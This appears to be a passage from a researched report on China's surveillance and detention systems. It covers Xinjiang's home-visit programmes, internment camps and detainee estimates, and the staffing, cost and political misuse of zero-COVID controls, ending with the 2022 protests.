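Local officials complained of working from early morning until midnight, with hardly any holidays, to keep the data up to date. Some of the strain shows in the Karakax List, where 29 of the 1,815 identity numbers (1.6 per cent) have the wrong number of digits. That error rate is not high, but all 29 numbers belong to relatives and acquaintances of the 311 detainees, and officials used that part of the file to judge the family.

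Other officials faked evidence of their work. A woman from Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that the people who were supposed to watch her under house arrest photographed her doing various things around the house, then went home. Later they sent the pictures to their superiors as if they had taken them on different days.

Her minders could do this because their superiors saw only photographs, which were much easier to produce than watching someone for days. Officials in the Becoming Family programme had the same opportunity. They had to hand in a signed card, group photographs, a record of each visit and a written reflection on what they had learned. Their departments graded the work as outstanding, pass or fail, and the grade could affect their careers. An official who left early with a good set of pictures might score as well as one who stayed all five days.

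Inspectors could visit the house unannounced, but someone would then have to check the inspectors. Every government department in Xinjiang set up an office to supervise its Becoming Family visits, which required more staff. The IJOP app logged locations, which could show that an officer had been to the house but not that the answers were true.

Pressure from above also distorts reports, and extra effort does not fix this. Deng and colleagues write that grid staff in China may exaggerate or invent small problems, such as dirty restaurants, so they can be seen solving them. They may also keep quiet about large protests, which suggest that they have failed. Officials in Karakax also had reason to be afraid. In April 2017 the county's Party committee ordered an investigation of its own local officials, covering their relatives, social networks and religious background. Like the officers who handled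 the IJOP's lists, they had little reason to be lenient.

### What continues

Grid management almost certainly continues, because it has become an ordinary part of local government in China. By the end of 2016, 93 per cent of the country's urban neighbourhoods and villages had adopted it. Officials increasingly describe their policies in Xinjiang as "social governance", according to Global Voices' *The normalization of Uyghur repression in the name of ‘social governance’* (2026). The Party leadership used the same term when it endorsed grids in 2013.

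Local officials were still gathering information used to detain people in 2023. Zenz (2026), in *Xinjiang’s repression of Uyghurs has evolved, not ended*, cites an insider's testimony that local authorities received quotas for short-term detentions early that year. People could be held for missing state ceremonies or owning fitness equipment, so someone was still recording attendance and checking inside homes. It is less clear whether village work teams or permanent local staff did this, and whether the teams were still in place in 2025 and 2026.

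The present state of Becoming Family is also uncertain. *My Kashi kinship* (Lu 2026), published in a state magazine in May 2026, is a former official's fond account of his ten-year bond with a Uyghur family near Kashgar. But Lu met the family through an anti-poverty scheme that began in the spring of 2016, before Chen arrived, and has kept in touch by telephone since leaving Xinjiang, so his account does not show that the programme continues. In August 2026 Human Rights Watch reported that China's leaders still made "social stability" a priority on visits to the region, which is compatible with compulsory home stays but does not show that they continue. The figure of 33 million days a year is an estimate for 2018 and may be far too high for 2026.

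## Internment camps and prisons

Mass detentions began in Xinjiang in late March 2017, seven months after Chen Quanguo arrived. By 2018 the authorities had locked up about one in eight minority adults in Konasheher, a county near Kashgar whose police records later leaked. Officials chose people using the IJOP's lists and notes on home visits, and also detained people to fill quotas. They sent detainees to internment camps, detention centres or prisons.

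The camps had smaller predecessors. Konasheher had "transformation through education" bases by 2014, and in 2015 a centre in Hotan city had room for 3,000 people. *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang* (Zenz, 2018) listed 73 tenders for building or enlarging re-education facilities, worth about 680 million yuan. Nearly all dated from March 2017 or later. Many required watchtowers, barbed wire and guardrooms, and one required cameras that left "no dead angles". Chinese officials denied the camps' existence until October 2018, when Xinjiang's governor described them as vocational training.

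### How people entered

In a speech on 28 May 2017, included in the Xinjiang Police Files, Chen criticised the police in Kizilsu for being too gentle. He told officers to treat people bound for re-education like serious criminals, with handcuffs, blindfolds and, if necessary, ankle shackles. In August the police in Ili prefecture added that hoods had to cover the whole face. Five officers arrested Omir Bekali when he came from Kazakhstan to visit his family. He said they put a black hood over his head and told him they did this to everyone.

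According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, police questioned Erbaqyt Otarbai, a Kazakh who hauled iron ore from a mine in the north, for two hours about Kazakhstan, mosques and prayer. They let him go but kept his phone, and he drove through the night to deliver his load. He was later held in a camp.

The Konasheher records show how little some people had done before they were detained. Rahile Omer was 14 when police took both her parents in July 2017. Officials first spared her because she was a schoolgirl, but detained her that September. The IJOP had flagged her for a connection to an existing police case, and Zenz concludes that the connection was her father, a government official who was also in detention.

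The authorities gave nursing mothers a one-year grace period. In 2018 inspectors reprimanded a township for not investigating one mother until eight days after hers ended. The case of Tunsagul Nurmemet shows that the line between camps and prisons was blurred from early on. The IJOP flagged her in June 2017, when she was 21 and nursing a baby. That December the authorities sentenced her to 16 years in prison for "gathering a crowd" and "picking quarrels", yet in the spring of 2018 she was on the list of a camp.

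The platform had recommended just over 10,000 of the county's roughly 23,400 detainees for detention or a closer look. The records do not link the rest to the platform, so many of them were probably detained because of quotas, local suspicion or older police files.

### A year at least

The camp manual in the China Cables is the best guide to the official rules. Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, approved it in November 2017. *A Xinjiang scholar's close reading of the China Cables* (Byler, 2019) goes through its 25 main points. The manual begins with prohibitions, including "never allow escapes" and "never allow abnormal deaths".

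Staff had to double-lock the dormitories and guard against escapes during lessons, meals, baths and toilet breaks. They taught Mandarin, law, the official line on religion, and "manner education", which covered obedience, friendship and changing clothes regularly. Detainees earned points for their "ideological transformation", study and discipline. The points affected whether they could contact their families and when they could leave.

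The manual also divided detainees into three levels of security. In September 2018 the Industrial Park camp, one of two large camps in Konasheher, had 4,528 detainees. Of these, 1,954 were under "strict management" and about 23 per cent were women. *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts* (Zenz 2019) reports that the manual prescribed "assault-style re-education" for people who resisted.

Detainees had to stay for at least a year and meet the political conditions before they could begin three to six months of intensive job training, so the full course took 15 to 18 months. Some people told ICIJ that they had left sooner, and Tursunay Ziavdun, a Uyghur woman, spent 11 months inside. When officials in Karakax considered a release, they also weighed the conduct of the detainee's relatives. In Konasheher, the camp briefed the family's village committee the day before each call from a detainee, and a guard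 took notes during the call. After release, the local police had to keep the person in sight for another year.

The written rules were much kinder than the conditions that former detainees described.

| Matter | Written rule | Former detainees' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Enough to eat, with respect for minority customs | Starvation rations and almost inedible meals |
| Contact with family | A phone call every week and a video call every month | Staff widely ignored the rule |
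| Health | Hygiene, disease control and medical care | Staff neglected urgent cases; one woman said she saw nine others die |
| Treatment | No "abnormal deaths" | Beatings, electric shocks and rape |

The rules show only what senior officials ordered. Photographs from a detention centre in Tekes county, in the north, support witnesses' accounts of what guards did on at least one point. The rules there mention police batons, but the guards in the pictures carry large wooden clubs, much like those Otarbai said guards used to beat people in his camp. Chen's account is hard to believe. He called the camps "humane" because they had air conditioning and daily meat, but three months later the Ili police told facilities to prevent heatstroke with ventilation and mung bean soup.

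### Guards, guns and informants

Konasheher's other large camp, known as the New camp, had four four-storey buildings, each with its own fenced yard, inside a high wall with watchtowers. In 2018 it held 3,722 people, guarded by 54 regular police and 280 assistants, or one guard for every 11 detainees. The Industrial Park camp had one for every 14. At the average of these rates, a million detainees would need about 80,000 police, more than two-thirds of the force that Zenz and Leibold estimated for all of Xinjiang. The actual share may have been lower if other camps had fewer guards per detainee, the force was larger than estimated, or fewer than a million people were held at once. In Qira county, 31 per cent of the assistant police worked at the camps.

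The authorities needed Uyghur guards but did not trust them with firearms. At the New camp, 258 of the 280 assistants were Uyghurs, but all six senior officers were Han. In the plans for the Tekes camp, only officers with Han names carried guns, while those with minority names carried batons, shields and forked poles.

Guards in the New camp's watchtowers had sniper rifles and machine guns. Chen ordered police to shoot dead anyone who ran even a few steps trying to escape. The camp's slightly milder written procedures required police to shout an order first and allowed them to fire a warning shot, but told them to shoot to kill if detainees still disobeyed. National guidance from the late 2000s, by contrast, had told Chinese police to limit their use of weapons. Zenz knows of no survivor who has described a successful escape.

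Moving detainees took even more staff than guarding them. A detainee going to hospital had to have at least four escorts, two of them police. On 8 October 2018, the Industrial Park camp planned to move 505 people, hooded and shackled, to another site with two escorts each. The plan required at least 1,010 escorts, as well as armed police in vehicles and officers along the route.

The authorities also watched the guards. In 2018 Wang Ruilei, a 23-year-old special police officer, ordered a chicken dish to his watchtower because he disliked the canteen food. He switched off the surveillance system to hide the delivery, which set off an alert at the Kashgar prefecture command centre. The centre controlled every camera in the prefecture's camps. His superiors confined him for three days.

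In addition to using cameras and locked doors, the Industrial Park camp had recruited 446 detainees, about one in ten, as informants and had a plainclothes police agent spying on the rest.

### How many people

Some of the main estimates give the number of people in the camps at one time, others give the number who had ever passed through, and one measures how many people the buildings could hold.

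| Estimate | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zenz, 2018 | Leaked police figures for 68 counties, witnesses and press reports | Several hundred thousand to just over 1 million |
| Chinese Human Rights Defenders, 2018 | Interviews with eight villagers | 1.1 million held at some point |
| Zenz, 2019 | Leaked local spreadsheets and other official data | 900,000 to 1.8 million held at some point since spring 2017 |
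| BuzzFeed News | Floor area of 347 compounds | Space for at least 1.01 million at once, including in prisons |

Zenz based his higher 2018 estimate on a leaked table that listed about 892,000 detainees but left out several large towns. He calculated the share of adults in detention in 27 counties where nearly everyone belonged to a minority, and rounded it down to 10 per cent. He assumed half that rate for areas with a Han majority. ChinaFile gives the share before rounding as 12.3 per cent, but the figures it prints, 693,273 detainees out of 4.45 million adults, give 15.6 per cent. Either way, rounding down to 10 per cent was cautious if the table is genuine. An exile media organisation in Turkey had received the table, and nobody has independently confirmed it.

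Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an advocacy group in Washington, asked one person from each of eight southern villages how many of their neighbours were in detention. The answers ranged from 8 to 20 per cent and averaged 12.8. The group rounded this down to 10 per cent and applied that rate to the whole region, although eight villages are a very small sample and conditions in the north were different.

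The figure of 1.8 million comes from Zenz's 2019 range, and he called it a "speculative upper limit". As a check, he found that in 2018 the Xinjiang government had given its minority areas 1.6 billion yuan to feed people in the camps, enough for just under a million. That works out at about 4.4 yuan per person per day. If the intended daily subsidy per person was higher, the money would have fed fewer people.

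BuzzFeed News' *China Secretly Built A Vast New Infrastructure To Imprison Muslims* identified more than 260 fortified compounds built since 2017, with at least one in nearly every county. BuzzFeed News later estimated how many people 347 compounds could hold by comparing their floor area with China's own standards for space per prisoner. This method doesn't depend on leaks or witnesses, but it can't show how many people were actually held. Some compounds may have been half empty and others badly overcrowded.

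### One county's records

The Konasheher files provide the most reliable figure because they cover almost the whole population of the county. Zenz's team wrote a program that searched 454 spreadsheets and found 184,803 adults from non-Han groups. The files contained at least one sign of detention, such as a date of arrest or the name of a camp, for 23,447 of them (12.7 per cent), and at least two signs for 22,762 (12.3 per cent), or about one in eight by either count. The program made some mistakes in both directions, but the small gap between the two results suggests that the figure does not depend on a few stray entries.

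The figure of one adult in eight includes people held in prisons and detention centres as well as camps. The two large camps held about 8,250 people, about a third of the total.

If the same rate had applied to all 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, and about 65 per cent of them were adults, as in Konasheher, slightly over a million people would have been detained, including prisoners. Detention was probably less common in areas with a Han majority, so the true number at any one time may well have been lower. A total of 1.8 million would then be plausible only if many people had left detention as others entered. The common figure of one million is reasonable for the camps and prisons together at their peak, but less certain for the camps alone.

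### Overcrowding

The security leadership knew that the facilities were too full. Zhao Kezhi, China's minister of public security, visited Xinjiang in June 2018 with officials from the finance and justice ministries. In the classified address that leaked with the Police Files, *Speech Given While Listening to the Report on Public Security* (Zhao, 2018), he spoke of "severely excessive detentions" in prisons and detention centres and warned of disease and uprisings. He said that Xi Jinping had ordered more staff, space and investment after another senior official reported on the prisons in April 2017.

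Zhao listed what Beijing had done. In 2017 the region had moved 27,000 prisoners to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs its own farms, towns and prisons. It had sent 794 others to neighbouring provinces and Sichuan. Beijing was backing 35 prison projects worth 4.52 billion yuan, which were to add 57,300 places by the end of 2018. It had approved 2,200 more prison posts since 2016, and lent 2,500 prison police from the rest of China and 1,200 officers for detention centres. Zhao still called the shortage of police "very large" and said the camps and prisons needed a great deal of money to run.

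A retired Han policeman using the name Wang Leizhan later testified that as many as 150,000 police recruits had come from other provinces. That seems too high, since it exceeds Zenz and Leibold's estimate for the entire Xinjiang force. But outsiders did serve in the camps, and they made up 13 of the 54 regular police at the New camp.

In ChinaFile, Zenz also uses the speech to support his estimate of one to two million detainees. Zhao said that separatist and related ideas had influenced two million people in Xinjiang, and that religious extremism had influenced more than two million in the south. He did not say that the authorities had detained these people or planned to, so the numbers are weak evidence of how many people were in the camps. His complaints about overcrowding and his building figures are better evidence that the number was very large.

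### From camps to prison sentences

Formal imprisonment grew alongside the camps. Chinese Human Rights Defenders calculated from official data that authorities in Xinjiang made nearly 228,000 criminal arrests in 2017, over 700 per cent more than the year before. Some of those arrested had been in camps first. Not every arrest leads to a conviction, but one list from Konasheher alone names 330 people sentenced for religious activities. One of them, Tursun Kadir, received 13 years. According to his file, he grew a beard under the influence of "religious extremism".

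After 2018, detention shifted further from camps to prisons. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Innovating Repression* includes testimony from a survivor that over 66 per cent of the detainees in the survivor's camp went to prison in 2019. This is one witness's account of one camp, but it is consistent with the many reports of former camp detainees receiving long sentences.

Chen had given a reason for this as early as May 2017. He said detainees could not be let out, because problems would follow, and that some might not be properly transformed "even after 3 or 5 years". Camps with courses of about 18 months were poorly suited to holding such people, whereas a prison sentence could hold them for ten years or more without anyone having to judge whether they had changed.

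The 57,300 places that Zhao announced could not have held most of a camp population in the hundreds of thousands. But builders kept enlarging detention sites in the second half of 2018, and the authorities could also have turned some camps into prisons, which might then have held some of the same people under a different legal classification.

### Factory work

Many other detainees went to work. Under the manual, each graduating group was to find employment, and local police and justice officials were to provide "follow-up help and education". Reporters and researchers found a large system of forced labour in Xinjiang, particularly in textiles. A former detainee in a job arranged by the camp and watched by the police remained under state control, even if the job paid a wage.

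Labour transfers also took people who had never been in a camp, since officials in Turpan, for example, wanted politically reliable workers. The number of transferred workers is therefore not a count of released detainees. In a report on the transfers, academics at Nankai University in eastern China described the accompanying security measures and called the camps a "drastic short-term measure". This suggests that supporters of the policy saw factory work as a more lasting way to supervise people.

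### Did everyone graduate in 2019?

In December 2019 the Xinjiang government announced that all the trainees in its centres had graduated. According to Nielsen's article *Kinas undertrykkelse fortsætter* (2026) in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, Beijing first denied that the camps existed, then called them necessary, and finally said they had closed.

Some evidence supports the claim. Satellite images show that by May 2019 the New camp in Konasheher had lost its visible security features, as had many other less heavily guarded sites. The timing also fits the manual, since people who entered in 2017 could have completed the course by 2019. Officials in Karakax had recommended releasing most of the detainees on their list. Even Human Rights Watch accepts that some camps appear to have closed.

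But "graduated" could describe people who had gone to a supervised factory rather than been freed, and the government has not published records that would show how many went to prison instead. Yalkun Uluyol, a researcher who documents abuses in Xinjiang, told SBS News that nearly 30 members of his wider family had been in detention or prison at various times. His father disappeared in June 2018, and Uluyol has not heard from him since.

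In June 2026 SBS News reported satellite evidence that detention facilities in Xinjiang were still expanding, and said hundreds of thousands of people were believed to be inside. The images are strong evidence that the authorities did not dismantle the whole system in 2019, but weaker evidence about the camps in particular, because an expanded compound may now be an ordinary prison and its size does not show how many people it holds. Most likely, the government did wind down much of the camp programme but kept a large share of its detainees locked up under criminal law.

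### Why surveillance did not replace mass detention

The police would not have needed to lock up one adult in eight if they could reliably identify dangerous people. Zhao claimed that the IJOP and similar methods had helped destroy 99.9 per cent of "dangerous terrorist gangs" before they acted. If that were true, detention on this scale would have added almost nothing to public safety. But his two groups of two million people consisted of those whose ideas he considered dangerous. Surveillance could show that someone prayed or phoned abroad, but not what they might do next.

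Zenz argues that officials came to distrust anyone whose state of mind they could not establish. Camp staff could watch detainees day and night, test them and question their families, yet Chen still doubted that he could safely release them. More cameras in the streets would not have resolved that doubt.

Officials also wanted detention to affect people outside the camps. Zhao praised the result of "transforming one person through education, steadying a household, stabilizing a region". The choice of detainees fits this aim. Zenz found in 2019 that the authorities had mostly detained men, especially heads of households, and that people aged 40 or over made up a larger share of detainees than of those left at home. A campaign aimed only at likely attackers would probably have focused on younger men. Detaining heads of households removed the people who passed on religion and held authority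 at home.

The secrecy of the camps is compatible with the view that they were meant to frighten people. Even staff could not compile overall figures, but villagers noticed that their neighbours had gone. Ziavdun recalled that people who met in the street would say, "ah you're still here!"

Zenz once regarded counterterrorism as mainly a pretext for assimilating the Uyghurs. After reading the Police Files, he partly changed his mind, and now thinks that Chen and other leaders sincerely believed in a threat they had greatly exaggerated. He cites the violent language in their closed speeches and the heavy weapons around camps full of unarmed people. The speeches are not conclusive, since officials have good reason to sound fierce to subordinates whatever they believe. But leaders who feared a whole population would have had a motive to detain people on slight suspicion and to try to remake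 the rest. As long as they treated ordinary religious practice and relatives abroad as signs of danger, better surveillance would have given them more people to detain.

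## The zero-COVID controls of 2020 to 2022

Under its zero-COVID policy, the Chinese government restricted the movement of the whole population, Han and minorities alike, to eliminate every coronavirus outbreak. The policy began with the lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020 and ended in December 2022. Thornton reports in *The A4 Movement* (2023) that up to 300 million people were under some form of lockdown in the months before the Communist Party congress of October 2022. That is more than twenty times the number of Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang.

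### Health codes, tests and sealed compounds

The health code was a barcode on a person's phone that showed green, yellow or red. Deng and colleagues describe how it worked. Users registered through an app from Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu and reported their health. The system combined their answers with location data and official records, such as lists of patients at fever clinics, then assigned a colour under rules written by the local government. Green let a person move freely, yellow meant seven days of quarantine and red meant fourteen. By March 2020 local governments and businesses across the country were using the codes, and guards checked them at entrances.

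Test results also fed into the code. In 2022 the health authorities wanted everyone in the major cities to have a testing booth within a 15-minute walk, according to the South China Morning Post's *China GDP*. When a test found an infection, officials classified the surrounding area. People in "sealed" zones had to stay at home, while those in "guarded" zones could go out. Infected people and their close contacts went to quarantine centres.

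| Kind of work | Main tasks | Who or what did most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Taking swabs, recording who entered which building, tracing contacts | Testing staff, phones, contact tracers |
| Judging | Assigning a colour to a person and a class to a neighbourhood | Software with local rules, health officials |
| Enforcing | Checking codes, guarding gates, moving people to quarantine, bringing food | Guards, neighbourhood staff, volunteers, hired workers |

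Software could make many more of the decisions under the zero-COVID controls than in Xinjiang. Officials could test for the virus with a swab, whereas no such test exists for disloyalty, and they could write a fixed rule for who counted as a close contact.

### The people behind the codes

The Economist article *Lockdown legions* (2022) shows how much labour the zero-COVID policy took even when there was little virus about. It gives the example of Gao Ying, a community health worker in Hangzhou, who collapsed three times in a lift in March 2022 on her way to a meeting about the virus. She had not slept in her own bed for two weeks, during which her city of 12 million people had recorded 54 cases with symptoms.

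Much of that labour came from about 110,000 neighbourhood committees, which had five to nine members each, or 550,000 to 990,000 people in total, plus volunteers. They organised testing, kept track of travellers and decided who could leave a locked-down compound. Shanghai alone had 3,000 contact tracers. Officials did not always coordinate, so one person might get calls from those responsible for their home, their workplace and somewhere they had recently been.

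Reports of full coverage may be exaggerated. Myanmar Digital News reported that Chengdu, in the southwest, had divided all its neighbourhoods into 126,000 "micro-grids" with 149,000 volunteers, each looking after an average of 12 households. Those volunteers would cover about 1.8 million households, far too few for a city of some 21 million people.

The work wore people out well before the highly infectious Omicron variant spread widely in China in 2022. Researchers interviewed 37 people on eight Shanghai estates in the summer of 2021 and found local staff exhausted after 18 months, according to the University of Exeter's *Chinese Communist Party zero-covid “volunteers” have suffered from stress and anxiety*.

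### What the controls cost

Provincial governments spent at least 352 billion yuan (51.6 billion US dollars) on containment in 2022, according to Reuters' *Chinese provinces spent at least $51.6 billion on COVID curbs in 2022* (2023). The true figure was higher, because only about 20 of the 31 provinces had published their spending. Guangdong, the largest spender, paid 71.1 billion yuan, or about 560 yuan per person. Its spending, which included vaccination as well as testing and enforcement, had grown by about half each year, according to CNN (2023).

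Estimates of the cost of a year of testing varied ninefold, mainly because analysts assumed different schedules. An article on Tsinghua University's website reports that Goldman Sachs put the cost of regular testing in the largest cities at 200 billion yuan, or 0.2 per cent of GDP. Nomura's estimate, reported in the same article, was 1.8 per cent if smaller cities were included and 70 per cent of the population took a test every 48 hours. Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated 1.5 per cent, according to Fortune (2022).

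An estimate based on the number of tests people took falls between these extremes. The China Project's *No more easy money from mass testing despite COVID zero* reports Soochow's estimate that local governments paid 174.6 billion yuan for 10.8 billion tests between April and June 2022. That is about 16 yuan per test and an average of one test per person in China every 12 days. A full year at this rate would have cost about 700 billion yuan, or 0.6 per cent of GDP. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, gives the same total for another year of mass testing and temporary quarantine sites.

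The economy lost much more than the government spent. Growth fell from 4.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2022 to almost nothing in the second, when the government locked down Shanghai. Shang-Jin Wei, an economist at Columbia University, put the lost output at 384 billion dollars, more than seven times the spending the provinces reported for 2022. He also thought the policy may have saved at least a million lives, worth up to a trillion dollars by the usual statistical methods, according to Project Syndicate's *The Zero-COVID Revolution?*. A government that used similar controls against dissent would bear the economic losses without saving lives.

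### Two months indoors in Shanghai

Shanghai, with 25 million residents, at first tried to avoid a full lockdown by closing individual neighbourhoods for 48 hours at a time and testing everyone in them. Daily new cases still rose from about 200 on 15 March 2022 to 3,500 on 27 March. The city closed its eastern half on 28 March and its western half on 1 April. Many households expected a few days indoors and had not stocked up on food. Qian's *Shanghai's Lockdown* (2022) found that over 70 per cent of residents lived in sealed zones in mid-April. Most restrictions lasted until 31 May.

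Shanghai had 4,563 neighbourhood committees, one for about every 5,500 people. One committee had fewer than ten staff for more than 6,000 residents. Urumqi had an estimated one person for every 41 residents during the Xinjiang campaign, although that figure included police and volunteers. Shanghai's committees now had to pass on orders from several government departments and arrange food and medical help for all the confined residents.

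The lockdown also confined many of the delivery and health workers it depended on. Thousands of delivery workers could not leave their compounds. Health workers were officially exempt, but many had to stay at home, and some who got out had no permit to drive. At the end of April the food delivery platforms handled 3.4 million orders a day, 54 per cent of the usual number. Neighbours formed WeChat groups to buy in bulk, often at high prices, but old people without smartphones had difficulty taking part.

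Other provinces worsened the shortages by closing motorway exits and service areas to keep the virus out. On 11 April the central government banned unauthorised closures, but five days later 92 toll stations and 38 service areas nearby were still shut. More than 20 hospitals also stopped some or all of their ordinary services in April, and demand for emergency care nearly doubled at those that stayed open.

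The quarantine centres grew from about 203,000 beds in mid-April to 300,000 at the end of the month, and held more than 270,000 patients at the peak. To staff the effort, Shanghai borrowed some 73,000 health workers from other provinces, equal to more than 40 per cent of its own doctors and nurses. This was possible because most of the country did not have a large outbreak at the time. If ten cities of Shanghai's size had locked down at once, there would have been few workers to borrow.

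The lack of staff and food was a bigger problem than the faults in the digital systems. The servers behind the testing code failed during a citywide test. Residents of one compound received yellow codes although the rules entitled them to green ones, probably because the health and data authorities had not coordinated.

Local officials often went further than their orders and kept people indoors in zones where the rules let them out. They were much more likely to lose their posts for letting the virus spread than for locking up healthy people. By May 2022 the authorities had dismissed, demoted or otherwise disciplined over 4,000 officials in connection with 51 outbreaks, about 80 per outbreak. Officials in Xinjiang's security campaign had similarly risked punishment for being lenient.

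### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Some customers travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. In June many of them found their health codes had turned red, although they had followed the virus rules. The red codes kept some people away from the city and stopped others from protesting outside the banking regulator, as Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* describes.

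City investigators found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, 446 of them in Henan and 871 elsewhere. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* names Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin as the officials who gave the order. Feng was a senior official in the Party body that oversees the city's police and courts, and Zhang headed the city's Communist Youth League. Both also had posts in the city's epidemic command centre. Two other officials and a manager at the city's data company carried out the order.

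Five people could restrict more than a thousand because guards were already checking codes. A station guard who saw a red code could not tell whether the reason was medical or political, and would turn the person away in either case. The order also had effects in other provinces. A woman in Qingdao had not left home, but her local code turned red a week after her Zhengzhou code did. However, the scheme relied on the pandemic checks and would have been useless once guards stopped asking for codes.

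The targeted depositors could complain publicly, and the story became national news within days. Feng lost his Party and government posts, Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three officials received demerits. Investigators did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer lists. In July, about ten depositors outside Henan reported red codes again, according to *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022).

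By August 2024 Zhang was Party chief of Zhengzhou's culture and tourism bureau, a post equal to her old rank, according to Bloomberg's *China's Promotion of Disgraced Covid Official Sparks Backlash* (2024). Party rules bar officials from promotion for up to two years after a serious warning, and about two years had passed. Caixin's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024) treats her return as one of several similar cases.

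### From the Urumqi fire to the blank-paper protests

By the autumn of 2022 many people had lost patience. Workers at Foxconn's iPhone factory in Zhengzhou climbed its fences to escape a lockdown there. In Urumqi, some residents had been unable to leave their homes since August. On 24 November a fire in an Urumqi apartment block killed ten people, according to the official count, and firefighters took three hours to put it out.

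Accounts differ on whether the lockdown trapped the victims. Thornton writes that someone had welded the exit doors shut. Officials denied that there were barricades, and the city's fire chief said that some residents' "ability to rescue themselves was too weak". *China loosens some restrictions in Xinjiang after COVID-19 lockdown protests* (Wu and Kang, 2022) does not settle the question, but cites a resident elsewhere in the city whose door had been chained shut. Even if the doors were open, the lockdown probably delayed the rescue. Videos showed that the hoses could not reach the fire, partly because quarantined residents' cars were in the way.

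The dead were Uyghurs, and their relatives told Walsh and Chen (2022) that the Xinjiang crackdown had already torn the families apart. Yet most of the marchers in Urumqi the next night appeared to be Han. A Uyghur woman in the city told Wu and Kang that Uyghurs were just as angry but feared being sent to prison or the camps. On 26 November the authorities let people in low-risk areas move around their neighbourhoods.

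By then students elsewhere were holding vigils. At a university in Nanjing, a student stood holding a blank sheet of paper after staff had reportedly removed posters about the fire. A man snatched the sheet away, and she kept her arms raised as if she still held it. Crowds in Shanghai and Beijing held up blank sheets too, and protests spread to at least 39 cities and more than 200 campuses. Some people in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down.

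The police identified many protesters within days. One man wore a balaclava and goggles to a Beijing protest, and changed his jacket in the bushes to lose officers who seemed to be following him. The police called him the next day because they had detected his phone near the protest, and three officers came to his door 20 minutes later. Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters* explains that small devices imitating phone masts record every phone that passes. The police also used face recognition and informants.

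An easier method is to ask a phone company which phones connected to a particular mast. Lokman Tsui, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told DW that this produces errors, but that the errors matter little if the aim is to frighten people rather than convict them. Most of those traced got a warning and had to promise not to protest again. Some, many of them young women, were later arrested again, and relatives and friends said dozens remained in detention.

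Surveillance worked much better after the protests than before. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) calls the gatherings a notable failure, since the security services mainly aim to stop large crowds from forming. The police could trace a phone once its owner had been at a protest, but they could hardly have picked out the protesters beforehand from the many millions who were tired of lockdowns. The visits and calls deterred further protests. The man in the balaclava said he was terrified and expected people to leave the streets.

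### Why the government gave up

On 7 December the government published ten measures that ended nearly all the controls. Wu Zunyou, chief epidemiologist at China's disease control centre, reportedly estimated that 80 per cent of the population caught the virus by mid-January. Officials counted nearly 60,000 deaths in hospital, and the real toll was probably far higher.

The protests came less than two weeks before zero-COVID ended, but the government had begun to relax its rules on 11 November, before the fire, with twenty measures that shortened quarantine and narrowed lockdowns. The Diplomat's *Decoding China's COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2023) therefore argues that the protests at most amplified a change already under way. The Spectator reports that Xinhua later gave a similar account, dating the discussions to 10 November. Xinhua had an obvious motive to play down the protests, but the published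 measures confirm that the easing came first.

The virus had also begun to spread despite the controls. In Pei's table of official figures, reported infections doubled in the week after 28 October and passed 4,000 a day around the end of November. These figures almost certainly leave out most people without symptoms, since Beijing alone reported 2,454 cases in 15 hours on 26 November. The World Health Organization judged that the virus was already spreading intensively before the government lifted the restrictions.

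Local governments were also short of money. Their income from land sales and similar sources fell by nearly 27 per cent in the first eight months of 2022, partly because of a property slump that had causes other than the controls. Cost and contagion together explain why the policy could not have continued for long. They are hard to separate, because a virus that spreads faster requires more tests, beds and guards.

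They do not explain why the policy ended so suddenly, at the start of winter and without enough fever medicine. On 22 November the government's pandemic task force still said that the policy would not change. Eight days later the official in charge of it spoke of a "new situation". Pei infers that Xi decided to end it at an unannounced meeting on 27 November, the second day of the largest protests. No official source confirms this, but on 2 December a district of Hangzhou held a session to study a recent meeting of the top leadership that had not been made public. Pei concludes that the protests turned a gradual exit into an abrupt one. This fits the dates better than either the official account or the view that protesters defeated the policy.

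Much of the lack of preparation was due to the October congress, at which Xi won a third term. Until it ended, local officials who stocked up on medicine or added hospital beds risked appearing to doubt a policy that Xi had personally defended.

### Where the comparison with Xinjiang fails

Zero-COVID was a public health policy, and its restrictions on a person normally ended with the infection or quarantine period. People in Xinjiang's camps had to stay at least a year and satisfy officials about their beliefs. Shanghai's lockdown confined far more people than the camps ever held, but officials did not use it to try to change what people thought. Even after the protests, the authorities did not carry out mass political detentions.

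Most people also cooperated at first. They installed the codes, queued for swabs and volunteered at the gates, because China had few deaths while other countries had many. The staffing and spending figures therefore underestimate what it would take to confine an unwilling population of the same size. But they overestimate what a government would need if it wanted only to prevent organised opposition. The health authorities had to find almost every infection, since one missed case could start a new outbreak, and they often confined whole cities to do so. A government with the narrower aim could overlook many people and let most of the others go to work.

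The government dismantled the testing booths and dismissed the migrant workers who had staffed much of the system, some without full pay, but it kept the neighbourhood network. In April 2024 the Party and the central government ordered local authorities to build a professional force of community workers within five years. According to the South China Morning Post's *It helped China enforce zero-Covid*, the force's purpose is to "maintain social stability and consolidate the party's long-term rule".

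## Surveillance in the rest of China and the use of language models

Police traced the blank-paper protesters with cameras and phone records from a nationwide surveillance network that is much older than zero-COVID. Skynet, a national programme that the government launched in 2011, put cameras in the main public places of cities. In 2015 nine Party and government bodies called for more cameras and for networks to link them. According to ChinaFile, which analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020, they wanted to fight crime, but also to improve "social management" and protect national security. The Sharp Eyes programme, which grew out of this policy, extended the networks to small towns and villages.

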